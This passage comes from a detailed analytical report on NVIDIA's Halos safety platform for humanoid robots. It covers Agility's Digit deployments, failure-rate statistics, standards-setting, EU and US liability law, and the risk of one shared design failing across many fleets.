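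| IGX Thor, which runs those algorithms | NVIDIA | No | Yes |
| Halos Core | NVIDIA | No | Planned |
| Handheld stop control | Agility, with FORT Robotics for Digit 5 | Yes | Yes |

NVIDIA wrote in its launch post that Agility was incorporating Halos OS, the whole software stack, but the press release of the same day mentions only Halos Core. The narrower description is safer to rely on.

This division of work makes Agility responsible for the most important safety figure, which is how often the system misses a person. NVIDIA can supply failure rates for the chip, but the miss rate depends on Agility's algorithms, training data and choice of sensors. If the algorithms don't recognise a worker kneeling behind a pallet, the independent safety controller receives no warning to act on.

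Agility also used NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab to develop Digit's whole-body control, which coordinates its legs, arms and balance, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*. Agility plans to standardise Digit's onboard computing on IGX Thor, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). That would simplify the design, but Agility would still need another processor to lower the robot if IGX Thor reset.

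Jonathan Hurst, one of Agility's founders, told MoveTheNeedle.news that safety decisions stay on the robot and that the independent safety system can act without a cloud connection. Agility's fleet software, Arc, assigns work but doesn't have to be running for the robot to stop.

FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls, is adding protections for Digit that work from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot immediately, and systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. FORT is also developing software with NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint, so its work for Digit may use that code.

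### Why reports confuse today's robots with future ones

In its June press release, NVIDIA wrote that Agility was the first to use Halos "to build safety into its humanoids working in factories, warehouses and logistics operations", then named Amazon, GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota as customers. A reader could easily conclude that the robots at those companies already had Halos. Quartz also put the two claims together, calling Agility the first company to incorporate parts of Halos into Digit, "which is already deployed" at the same four customers.

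Agility says IGX Thor is for its "forthcoming 5th-generation robot". The deployed robots are version 4, Velagapudi told Torres in an interview in *What's New at Agility Robotics*.

Digit 4 will also remain in use for some time. In October 2026, the logistics company GXO said it would bring Digit to two more sites, in North Carolina and Tennessee. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, those deployments should start with Digit 4 in early 2027 and move to Digit 5 once that model is commercially available. The robots at the new sites will probably still be working behind barriers in spring 2027.

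The dates for Digit 5 have slipped. In 2025, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics Sharpens Safety Focus*. In August 2026, Ticong (2026) reported in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* that the first units would reach customers that December. When Agility unveiled the robot on 15 September, it scheduled early access for the first half of 2027 and general sale for the end of that year. The delay could improve safety if Agility uses the time for testing. Ticong also reported that wider deployment would follow only after Agility had gathered operational and safety data.

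Agility has sometimes claimed more progress than this, telling McKinsey that cooperative safety was a hard problem, "but we have solved it". In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described cooperative safety as a development objective for Digit 5, and 凤凰网 cautioned that only real deployments would show how the functions perform in complex factories over long periods. A prototype that sits down when someone comes round a corner shows that the method can work, but doesn't establish how often it fails.

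Agility does not appear to have announced any certification for Digit 5 since June, or any customer site where a Digit works outside barriers. Gend's *Meet your robotic coworker* mentions a successful safety inspection of Digit at a customer's site and checks recognised by OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator. This is weak evidence because it comes from a technology vendor's blog. A Digit in a workcell also has no person detector, so an inspection of one wouldn't cover person detection.

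### What 65,000 hours of operation can show

Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, put the number of customer sites at nine. At GXO's site in Georgia, Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes. This is substantial experience for a humanoid maker and probably taught Agility's engineers a lot about falls, worn parts and software errors.

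Digit's 65,000 hours of operation are far too few to establish a low failure rate. Even with no dangerous failures, the 3/*N* rule would give an upper bound of 3 ÷ 65,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 46 times the SIL 2 limit. Agility doesn't appear to have published the number of failures, so even this bound is hypothetical.

The barriers limit the evidence further. If a Digit fell over inside its workcell, it would probably hurt no one, but the same fall in an open aisle could crush a worker's foot. An injury-free record would therefore show that the barriers work, but almost nothing about a person detector that wasn't installed. Agility has also changed the legs and raised the maximum load from about 35 to 50 pounds, so even Digit 4's record of falls may not apply to the new robot.

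Agility has strong reasons to remove the barriers. It earned about $1.8 million in 2025 and made an operating loss of $140 million, according to Claims Journal. It has more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, but these depend on the robot meeting agreed specifications and delivery milestones, so Agility has a reason to do the safety work properly and is under pressure to finish it soon. The company plans to expand in Europe early in 2027, when the new EU Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive.

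NVIDIA also has a financial interest in Agility. The Next Web's *Agility Robotics is reportedly going public via a $2.5B SPAC deal* (2026) listed NVIDIA, Amazon, SoftBank and Foxconn as backers. Agility's choice of Halos may well be sound engineering, but it is weaker evidence of demand than the same choice by a company without NVIDIA's backing.

### Who has joined the inspection laboratory

In June 2026, NVIDIA counted 43 members of its Halos inspection laboratory, with 16 in vehicles, 23 in robotics and 4 in both. Although 27 members therefore have some involvement in robotics, far fewer make robots. The press release lists partners in the wider Halos programme, who are not necessarily laboratory members but give an idea of the mix of companies.

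| Type of organisation | Partners that NVIDIA named |
|---|---|
| Robot and vehicle makers | Agility (humanoids), KION Group (forklifts and warehouse vehicles) |
| Suppliers of chips and sensors | Infineon, NXP Semiconductor, STMicroelectronics, Texas Instruments |
| Suppliers of industrial computers | Advantech, NexCobot |
| Suppliers of operating systems and communications software | Acontis, FreeRTOS, QNX |
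| Developers of safety applications | FORT Robotics, Inventec, Lyte AI, Neurealm |
| Certifiers | TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, exida, SGS, CertX |

Agility is the only humanoid maker among these adopters. Suppliers have good reason to join early because their parts have to work with IGX Thor before anyone can build a robot from them. Robot makers can then buy a compatible microcontroller or computer instead of designing one.

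A chip supplier can become a member without making a robot, and a robot maker can join before it has a design to inspect. The number of members therefore doesn't indicate how many robots use Halos or how many have passed an inspection.

### Agile ONE SN and makers without Halos

Agile Robots was still only planning to integrate Halos when it announced Agile ONE SN, its Jetson Thor reference humanoid, in October 2026. NVIDIA runs Halos for Robotics on IGX Thor, so Agile Robots might replace the Jetson computer or add a separate safety computer beside it. It could also leave the computer unchanged and connect the robot to NVIDIA's building-camera software, which would count as using Halos but would protect people only where cameras were installed. A buyer should ask which parts will be in the robot when it ships. This is particularly important for a reference design, because developers who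 copy the early version may also copy its gaps.

Most humanoid makers that use NVIDIA's products have announced even less. Of the nine companies NVIDIA named in 2024 as users of its upcoming humanoid platform, only Agility appears to have publicly adopted Halos for Robotics. Boston Dynamics and Figure were among the early adopters of Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's general robot computer, and Unitree supplies the body for NVIDIA's other reference humanoid. Many of these companies' robots therefore contain Jetson Thor, which appears to lack functional-safety support.

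A maker can build a safe robot without Halos. Agility's onboard controller and category 1 stop predate it, and another company could buy similar parts from an industrial safety supplier. Damion Shelton, Agility's co-founder, told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that Agility and Boston Dynamics were working on safety standards for workplace robots (Shelton (2026)). If a company doesn't mention Halos, customers can conclude only that its safety design must come from somewhere else, and they should ask to see it.

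### Allegations about thin safety processes

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel sued Figure, one of the best-funded American humanoid makers, in a federal court in California. Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, alleged that it had fired him in September for raising safety concerns. His lawsuit gives outsiders a rare, one-sided account of how a humanoid company makes safety decisions.

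According to the complaint, Gruendel warned Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure gutted a safety plan after presenting it to investors who then funded the company. Figure responded that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It called the allegations false and said it would discredit them in court.

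These are allegations in an employment dispute, so they can't establish how Figure's robots behave or how the company runs its safety work. But they refer to evidence that a court or customer could check, such as impact measurements, incident records and successive versions of the safety plan. The case is also a reason not to judge a company by its public commitments alone, since Figure, like Agility, was working on standards for humanoids that operate near people, according to heise online.

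In *Built for the Real World*, Agility argues that companies whose demonstration robots bump into or strike people have not prioritised their safety architecture. This is a competitor's opinion, and a video can't show whether a company has a safety controller. But a robot that hits a bystander in a public demonstration plainly lacked adequate protection at that moment, whatever its maker has planned.

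Security can also be a weak point. Shelton told the subcommittee that researchers had found a way to remotely take over a Chinese humanoid sold in the United States for less than $20,000. He didn't name the model, but the description fits Unitree's G1, which NVIDIA uses in its GR00T walkthrough. An intruder who controlled a robot could make it move dangerously while every part worked as designed, and a stopping function would help only if the intruder couldn't switch it off.

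### The incident data that customers would need

Shelton also told the senators that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". Two of Agility's principles for AI are to measure how well safety models perform, including how reliably the system detects their failures, and to monitor deployed robots for poor performance and unfamiliar conditions. If Agility publishes the results once Digit 5 is in use, customers could begin to use them to judge the system.

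| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Hours and encounters with people outside barriers | How much exposure the record covers |
| People the robot failed to detect | The miss rate, by posture, lighting and clothing |
| Time and distance from detection to rest, with and without a load | Whether the robot detects people early enough |
| Falls and failed attempts to sit | How often the safe state fails |
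| Contacts, with estimated force, and injuries | Actual harm |
| Hardware and software versions | Which robots the results apply to |

Injury reports alone would not be enough. American employers must report deaths and the most severe injuries to OSHA, but those reports don't include how many hours robots ran without an accident. They also leave out near misses, which happen much more often and could expose a problem before anyone is hurt.

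Missed detections are hard to count because a robot can't log a person it didn't detect. Agility would need a separate record, such as video from building cameras, and people to compare a sample of it with the robot's log. The cameras should use a different detector from the robot's, or reviewers should watch some of the footage themselves.

Even the early-access period could be informative. If 20 robots each ran 20 hours a day for 180 days and met ten people an hour, they would operate for 72,000 hours and have 720,000 encounters. A detector that missed one person in 10,000 would miss about 72 people, enough for a careful review to find the problem. But even if no dangerous failure occurred, the upper bound on the hourly rate of such failures would still be about 40 times the SIL 2 limit.

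A fleet of 500 robots on the same schedule would run 3.65 million hours in a year. That would be enough to show a rate of dangerous failures below the SIL 2 limit, provided the robots had no such failures, spent those hours among people and kept the same safety software throughout.

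## Whether a platform supplier can set safety practice

A safety method becomes de facto practice when most firms follow it because it is the cheapest one that certifiers and customers accept, even though no law requires it. Halos for Robotics has not reached that point. Only one humanoid maker has announced that it is building Halos into a robot, and Blanchard (2026), in *How NVIDIA is Building a Critical Safety Layer for Physical AI*, cautions that a single deployment does not establish an industry standard. Blanchard works for Futurum, an analyst firm that does business with technology companies. But practice in a young industry can settle quickly, and start-ups with no safety department have to get their methods from outside the company.

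### What could make Halos the usual choice

NVIDIA's pre-assessed parts should appeal most to small companies. Analysing a computer for certification costs about the same whether a maker sells 50 robots or 50,000, while a more expensive computer adds to the cost of every robot. If, to use invented figures, IGX Thor saved a maker $3 million in analysis but cost $2,000 more per robot than the alternative, it would be cheaper for production runs below 1,500 robots. A maker planning 20,000 would do better to pay for its own analysis. The start-ups that save most are also the most likely to lack a safety method of their own.

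Certifiers' familiarity with NVIDIA's reports could matter as much as price. Six certifiers recognise NVIDIA's laboratory, and engineers who have read several Halos reports will know what to look for in the next one. A maker with an unfamiliar design may have to answer more questions. 杨 expects early checks by NVIDIA's engineers to shorten the path from the laboratory to the customer's site, though no maker has yet completed it. No certifier appears to require a report from NVIDIA, and doing so would turn away customers who use other chips.

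Free code also spreads NVIDIA's choices. According to NVIDIA, a developer can install and run the building-camera blueprint with a single prompt to an AI agent, using two ready-made sets of instructions. People who install software that easily often keep its default settings, so the example's emergency-stop distance of 1 metre could become common in warehouses without anyone having shown that it is enough.

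NVIDIA's two reference humanoids currently work against Halos because they use Jetson Thor, so a start-up that copies either design gets a robot without IGX Thor's safety features. Putting IGX Thor and a safety microcontroller into the reference design would probably influence more makers than adding members to the inspection laboratory.

Large customers have more direct power over safety practice than NVIDIA does. If Amazon or Toyota wrote a Halos inspection into its purchase contracts, a humanoid maker that wanted the order would have to get one. Blanchard suggests watching whether inspection changes from a selling point into a requirement. Customers could just as easily ask for certification to a published standard and let the maker choose the computer.

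### NVIDIA's part in writing the standards

NVIDIA also helps write the standards that certifiers apply. In its launch post, NVIDIA says it holds the "convenorship" of IEC 61508 and of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned specification for AI in safety functions. It also says it leads an ad hoc group in the IEC's committee for industrial automation and contributes to ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for robots that balance.

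These are NVIDIA's own descriptions, and the first is imprecise. The IEC has separate teams to maintain IEC 61508, one for software and one for hardware and systems, and NVIDIA doesn't specify which it leads.

A convenor runs a working group's meetings and can strongly influence a draft's structure, but cannot adopt the draft. Experts nominated by national standards bodies work out the text by consensus, and the national bodies then vote. A full international standard needs support from two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Rival chip companies can nominate experts too.

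The more realistic concern is that a standard might favour the kind of evidence NVIDIA already has. For example, ISO/IEC TS 22440 could accept a program like the Safety AI Monitor as sufficient protection against unfamiliar images. NVIDIA's customers would already have such a program, while everyone else would have to build or buy one. But a committee without engineers who had built these systems could easily write requirements that nobody can meet.

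NVIDIA claims less influence over ISO 25785-1, to which it is a contributor. Humanoid makers need this standard most, and until ISO publishes it, a supplier's method can more easily become common practice.

### Other chips, separate controllers and in-house designs

A maker can avoid Halos without giving up functional safety. Industrial suppliers such as Pilz and SICK sell certified safety controllers that can work beside any AI computer, as described earlier for Jetson Thor. Qualcomm also markets processors for industrial robots. Tesla designs its own chips for its Optimus humanoid, so it would have little reason to switch to IGX Thor just to use Halos.

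NVIDIA supports these safety features only on IGX Thor, which limits its influence on safety practice. A company that already ships humanoids with Jetson Thor may find it cheaper to add a separate safety controller than to change computers.

NVIDIA lists Boston Dynamics as an existing member of the inspection laboratory, but Boston Dynamics doesn't appear to have announced that its Atlas humanoid will use Halos. A large robot maker can join the laboratory to follow NVIDIA's work or have one component inspected, and still keep its own safety design.

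Chinese makers are a harder case because their access to NVIDIA's hardware depends on two governments. The United States restricts exports of NVIDIA's most powerful data-centre chips, and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged domestic companies from buying some of the chips still available. Robot computers are much less powerful than data-centre chips, and Unitree's part in the reference humanoid shows that at least one leading Chinese maker can build around Jetson Thor. A maker that fears losing access would still take a risk by tying its safety certification to IGX Thor. China's planned compulsory standards could also matter more to these companies than NVIDIA's recommendations.

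### What happened to two driving-safety models

Suppliers have tried to set safety practice before, in self-driving cars. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance chips and software, published *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns rules of careful driving into formulas. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is:

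*d* = *uρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*u* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*B*

Here *u* is the speed of the rear car and *w* is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* in that time, and then brakes at *b* or more. The front car brakes at no more than *B*. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. If the rear car is sure to brake at 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres. If it is sure to brake at 6, the distance falls to 22 metres. Much of the decision about safety therefore lies in choosing the numbers that go into the formula.

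NVIDIA introduced its own driving safety model, the Safety Force Field, in 2019. It calculates the space each road user would need to stop safely and rules out actions that would make those spaces overlap. Mobileye publicly accused NVIDIA of copying its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model.

Intel, which owned Mobileye, then led an IEEE working group on the subject and offered RSS as a starting point. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, was published in 2022 and lists the assumptions a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. It does not require either company's model or set the numerical values.

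Mobileye kept RSS in its own products, and a few other companies, including Baidu and Valeo, announced plans to use it. NVIDIA built the Safety Force Field into its own driving software. Neither model became the method every car maker uses. The suppliers had more success getting the industry to agree on which assumptions a developer must state.

Something similar could happen with humanoids. A standard could require every maker to state how fast a worker might walk, how far they might reach and whether they might be crouching, without requiring Halos. Any chip can calculate the RSS formula, but Halos for Robotics runs on IGX Thor, which puts NVIDIA at a disadvantage Mobileye didn't have. But Halos comes with assessed parts that could save a maker work, while RSS was mainly a set of rules.

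### Who is responsible for a robot in Europe

In the European Union, a humanoid maker remains responsible for its robot even if NVIDIA supplied the computer, trained the policy and inspected the design. The new rules in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, apply from 20 January 2027. The 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force until then. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gives that date after this summer's changes to EU rules on AI.

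The manufacturer is the company that makes a machine, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. It has to assess the risks, prepare technical documentation, show that the machine meets the safety requirements and sign a declaration that makes it responsible for compliance. A humanoid that lacks only the software for its intended job still counts as a complete machine, so its manufacturer can't avoid these duties by leaving the customer to install a robot policy.

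| Situation | Who has the manufacturer's duties |
|---|---|
| A company sells a humanoid under its own name | That company |
| An importer sells a foreign humanoid under the importer's brand | The importer |
| A warehouse makes an unplanned change that adds a risk and requires new protection involving the safety controls | The warehouse, for the modified machine |
| A supplier sells a separate safety component | The supplier for the component, and the robot maker for the robot |
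| A firm builds a robot specially for research and temporary laboratory use | Nobody, because the regulation does not apply |

If a warehouse operator uses NVIDIA's building-camera software to add muting to a forklift whose maker never planned for it, the operator could take on the manufacturer's duties for the altered forklift. The regulation covers digital changes as well as physical ones.

NVIDIA could have its own duties under the regulation if it sells a safety component. The regulation's definition of a safety component includes software designed to perform a safety function and sold separately, and its list of examples includes "logic units to ensure safety functions". Halos Core probably falls outside the definition if it only supports a safety function that the robot maker writes. The blueprint's Safety Decision Maker comes closer to meeting the definition because it sends the command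 to restore or suspend a forklift's protection. Giving the software away would not necessarily exempt NVIDIA, since the regulation covers free products supplied as part of a business.

The maker's duties also cover some behavioural safety, because the maker has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes readily predictable human behaviour. For example, it is fairly predictable that a supervisor in a hurry will tell a humanoid to stack boxes against a fire exit. The regulation doesn't specify how a robot should recognise such an order, so the maker would have to find a method or restrict what the robot can do.

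### When an outside body has to check the robot

Under the EU's machinery regulation, manufacturers can check most machines themselves before selling them. Humanoids are not on the regulation's list of machines that need a special procedure, but an officially designated outside body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A person detector that continues to learn at work would clearly need this assessment. The definitions leave it unclear whether a detector would also need it if its maker fixed the network's weights before sale.

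The manufacturer of a person detector sold as a separate device can do the assessment alone only if it follows harmonised standards, or equivalent EU specifications, that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially listed, and products that follow them are presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. An inspection certificate from NVIDIA's laboratory has no such legal effect.

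If the planned European version of ISO 25785-1 becomes a harmonised standard, following it could become the cheapest accepted way for makers to show compliance, whichever chip they use. Until suitable standards exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to limit their liability by basing risk assessments on current technical standards and considering the state of science and technology. This could give NVIDIA some indirect influence, because if Halos became widely regarded as good engineering, a maker that used less protection might have to explain why.

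The rules for AI in machines are less settled. Under an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the relevant machinery requirements.

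Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that this leaves workers' protection uncertain, because a standard can't create a right that the law doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and that keeps no record that could show why. They want the companies that design, make and deploy such machines to remain responsible for them. EUROGIP answers part of this concern by noting that the existing machinery requirements still apply in full, but agrees that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

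### Compensation after an injury

Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product injures someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), so the rules may take effect later in some countries.

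The EU Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the company was careless. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the directive covers stand-alone software as well as products that software controls. Software and AI developers count as manufacturers under the directive's introductory text, according to DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*.

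NVIDIA could therefore be liable alongside the robot maker if a defect in its chip or software injured a worker. Reed Smith adds that companies can't use a contract to exclude liability for software defects. NVIDIA's warning that developers use GR00T N1.6 at their own risk may help NVIDIA in a dispute with a robot maker, but it would not stop an injured worker from making a claim. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption probably wouldn't protect the blueprint, because NVIDIA supplies it as part of its business of selling robot computers.

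In the United States, a humanoid needs no general safety approval before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 puts the main duty for workplace safety on the employer, who must keep the site free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. A warehouse operator can't pass that duty to Agility or NVIDIA by buying a certified robot. OSHA, the workplace regulator, can use voluntary industry standards as evidence that a hazard is recognised, so common practice can carry legal weight even when no law requires it.

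State law governs most product liability claims. Workers' compensation rules usually prevent injured employees from suing their employer, which gives them more reason to sue the robot's maker and suppliers. Many states do not hold a component supplier liable just because a dangerous machine used its non-defective part. The supplier can be liable if the part was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in integrating the part and that integration made the product defective.

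If NVIDIA's engineers help makers adjust their robots, as 杨 reported, they could bring the company closer to the second kind of liability. That risk gives NVIDIA a reason to do the work carefully, but it could also lead its lawyers to limit the advice that inexperienced makers need most.

### Is Halos another CUDA?

TMTPost's *机器人进工厂，先过英伟达这一关* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, calls Halos the robot era's first toll booth and compares it with CUDA, the software that lets programmers use NVIDIA's graphics chips for general calculations. NVIDIA gave CUDA away, promoted it in universities and kept adding libraries that made AI programs run well on its chips, and switching to other chips became expensive. The commentary gives the example of AMD's MI300X, which had 192 GB of memory against 80 GB for NVIDIA's H100, but whose buyers faced the cost of moving their software.

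According to the commentary, Halos adds a "compliance lock". A company that moves a CUDA program to a non-NVIDIA chip has to rewrite and test it. A robot maker that replaces IGX Thor may also need a certifier to reassess the stopping function. The maker could therefore stay with NVIDIA even if a rival offered a better, cheaper computer.

Concern about depending on NVIDIA is reasonable, although certification makes any supplier's safety part hard to replace. A maker that switched from one firm's safety controller to another's would need a new assessment. NVIDIA's case is different because it may also supply the robot policy, the simulator and the inspection. If it raised its prices or ended support for a module, the maker would have to replace several things at once.

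A robot maker that switched from NVIDIA to another supplier could keep some of the system. QNX runs on other companies' chips, several firms make suitable safety microcontrollers, and motor drives that use FSoE can take commands from another controller. Programs written for the Functional Safety Island would take more work to move, and NVIDIA's inspection certificate would not apply to a rival's computer. A maker can limit its dependence on NVIDIA by keeping the final stop decision on a separate controller, so that it could change the AI computer without redesigning the whole stopping function.

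NVIDIA presents Halos as a "shared, standards-aligned foundation" to replace the "ad hoc" safety systems that robot makers build for themselves. Agility's history gives this argument some support, since one early Digit fell over when it lost contact with its external safety controller, and other start-ups could easily make the same mistake. But Agility solved that problem by changing its own robot, and even with NVIDIA's pre-assessed parts it would have had to work out how to bring Digit safely to a halt.

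NVIDIA has the better argument about the computer itself, since few start-ups could analyse such a chip themselves. A well-examined shared part is likely to be safer than a hurried substitute, as long as the robot maker doesn't treat it as a complete safety system. Agility's decision is too little evidence for NVIDIA's claim that the whole industry is ready for Halos, since Agility is only one customer.

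### When one flaw reaches many fleets

A shared design can make accidents less common on average while making a very large failure more likely. In an invented example, ten makers each have 1,000 robots. A stopping function has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw if a maker designs its own, and a 2% chance if all ten use the same better-tested design. Sharing the design cuts the expected number of flawed robots from 1,000 to 200, but it raises the chance that all 10,000 are flawed from one in ten billion to 2%, assuming that the separate designs fail independently.

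| | Ten separate designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots with a flaw | 1,000 | 200 |
| Chance that at least one maker has a flaw | 65% | 2% |
| Chance that all 10,000 robots have a flaw | 1 in 10 billion | 2% |

The shared design is much better on the first two measures and much worse on the third. In practice the difference would be smaller, because separate designs often use the same sensors, copy the same examples or train detectors on similar data.

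In the car industry, Takata supplied airbag inflators to many competing manufacturers, and the propellant in some of them could deteriorate and make the inflator explode. The recalls covered about 67 million airbags in the United States alone. Buying from a different car maker did not necessarily protect a driver, because that car could have the same inflator.

Makers can also find flaws in a shared part sooner. If a fault occurs once in a million hours and each robot runs 4,000 hours a year, it would occur about four times a year in one fleet of 1,000 and about 40 times across all ten fleets. But if each maker investigates its own four cases in private, nobody may notice that all the cases have the same cause.

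The Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer to inform national authorities immediately when its robot presents a risk, but not to warn competitors that use the same computer. NVIDIA is in the best position to identify which other makers a fault affects, so its supply agreements should require makers to report suspected faults in Halos, and NVIDIA should promptly warn the others affected. A public list of known faults by hardware and software version would let customers check their robots too.

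A software update can correct a fault in ten makers' robots within days, but it can introduce one just as quickly. Makers could first install a new version on a small number of robots behind barriers. They could also keep another supplier's system for stopping the robot, which the update wouldn't change. If a Halos update disabled the camera system, a laser scanner wired to a separate controller might still detect a worker.
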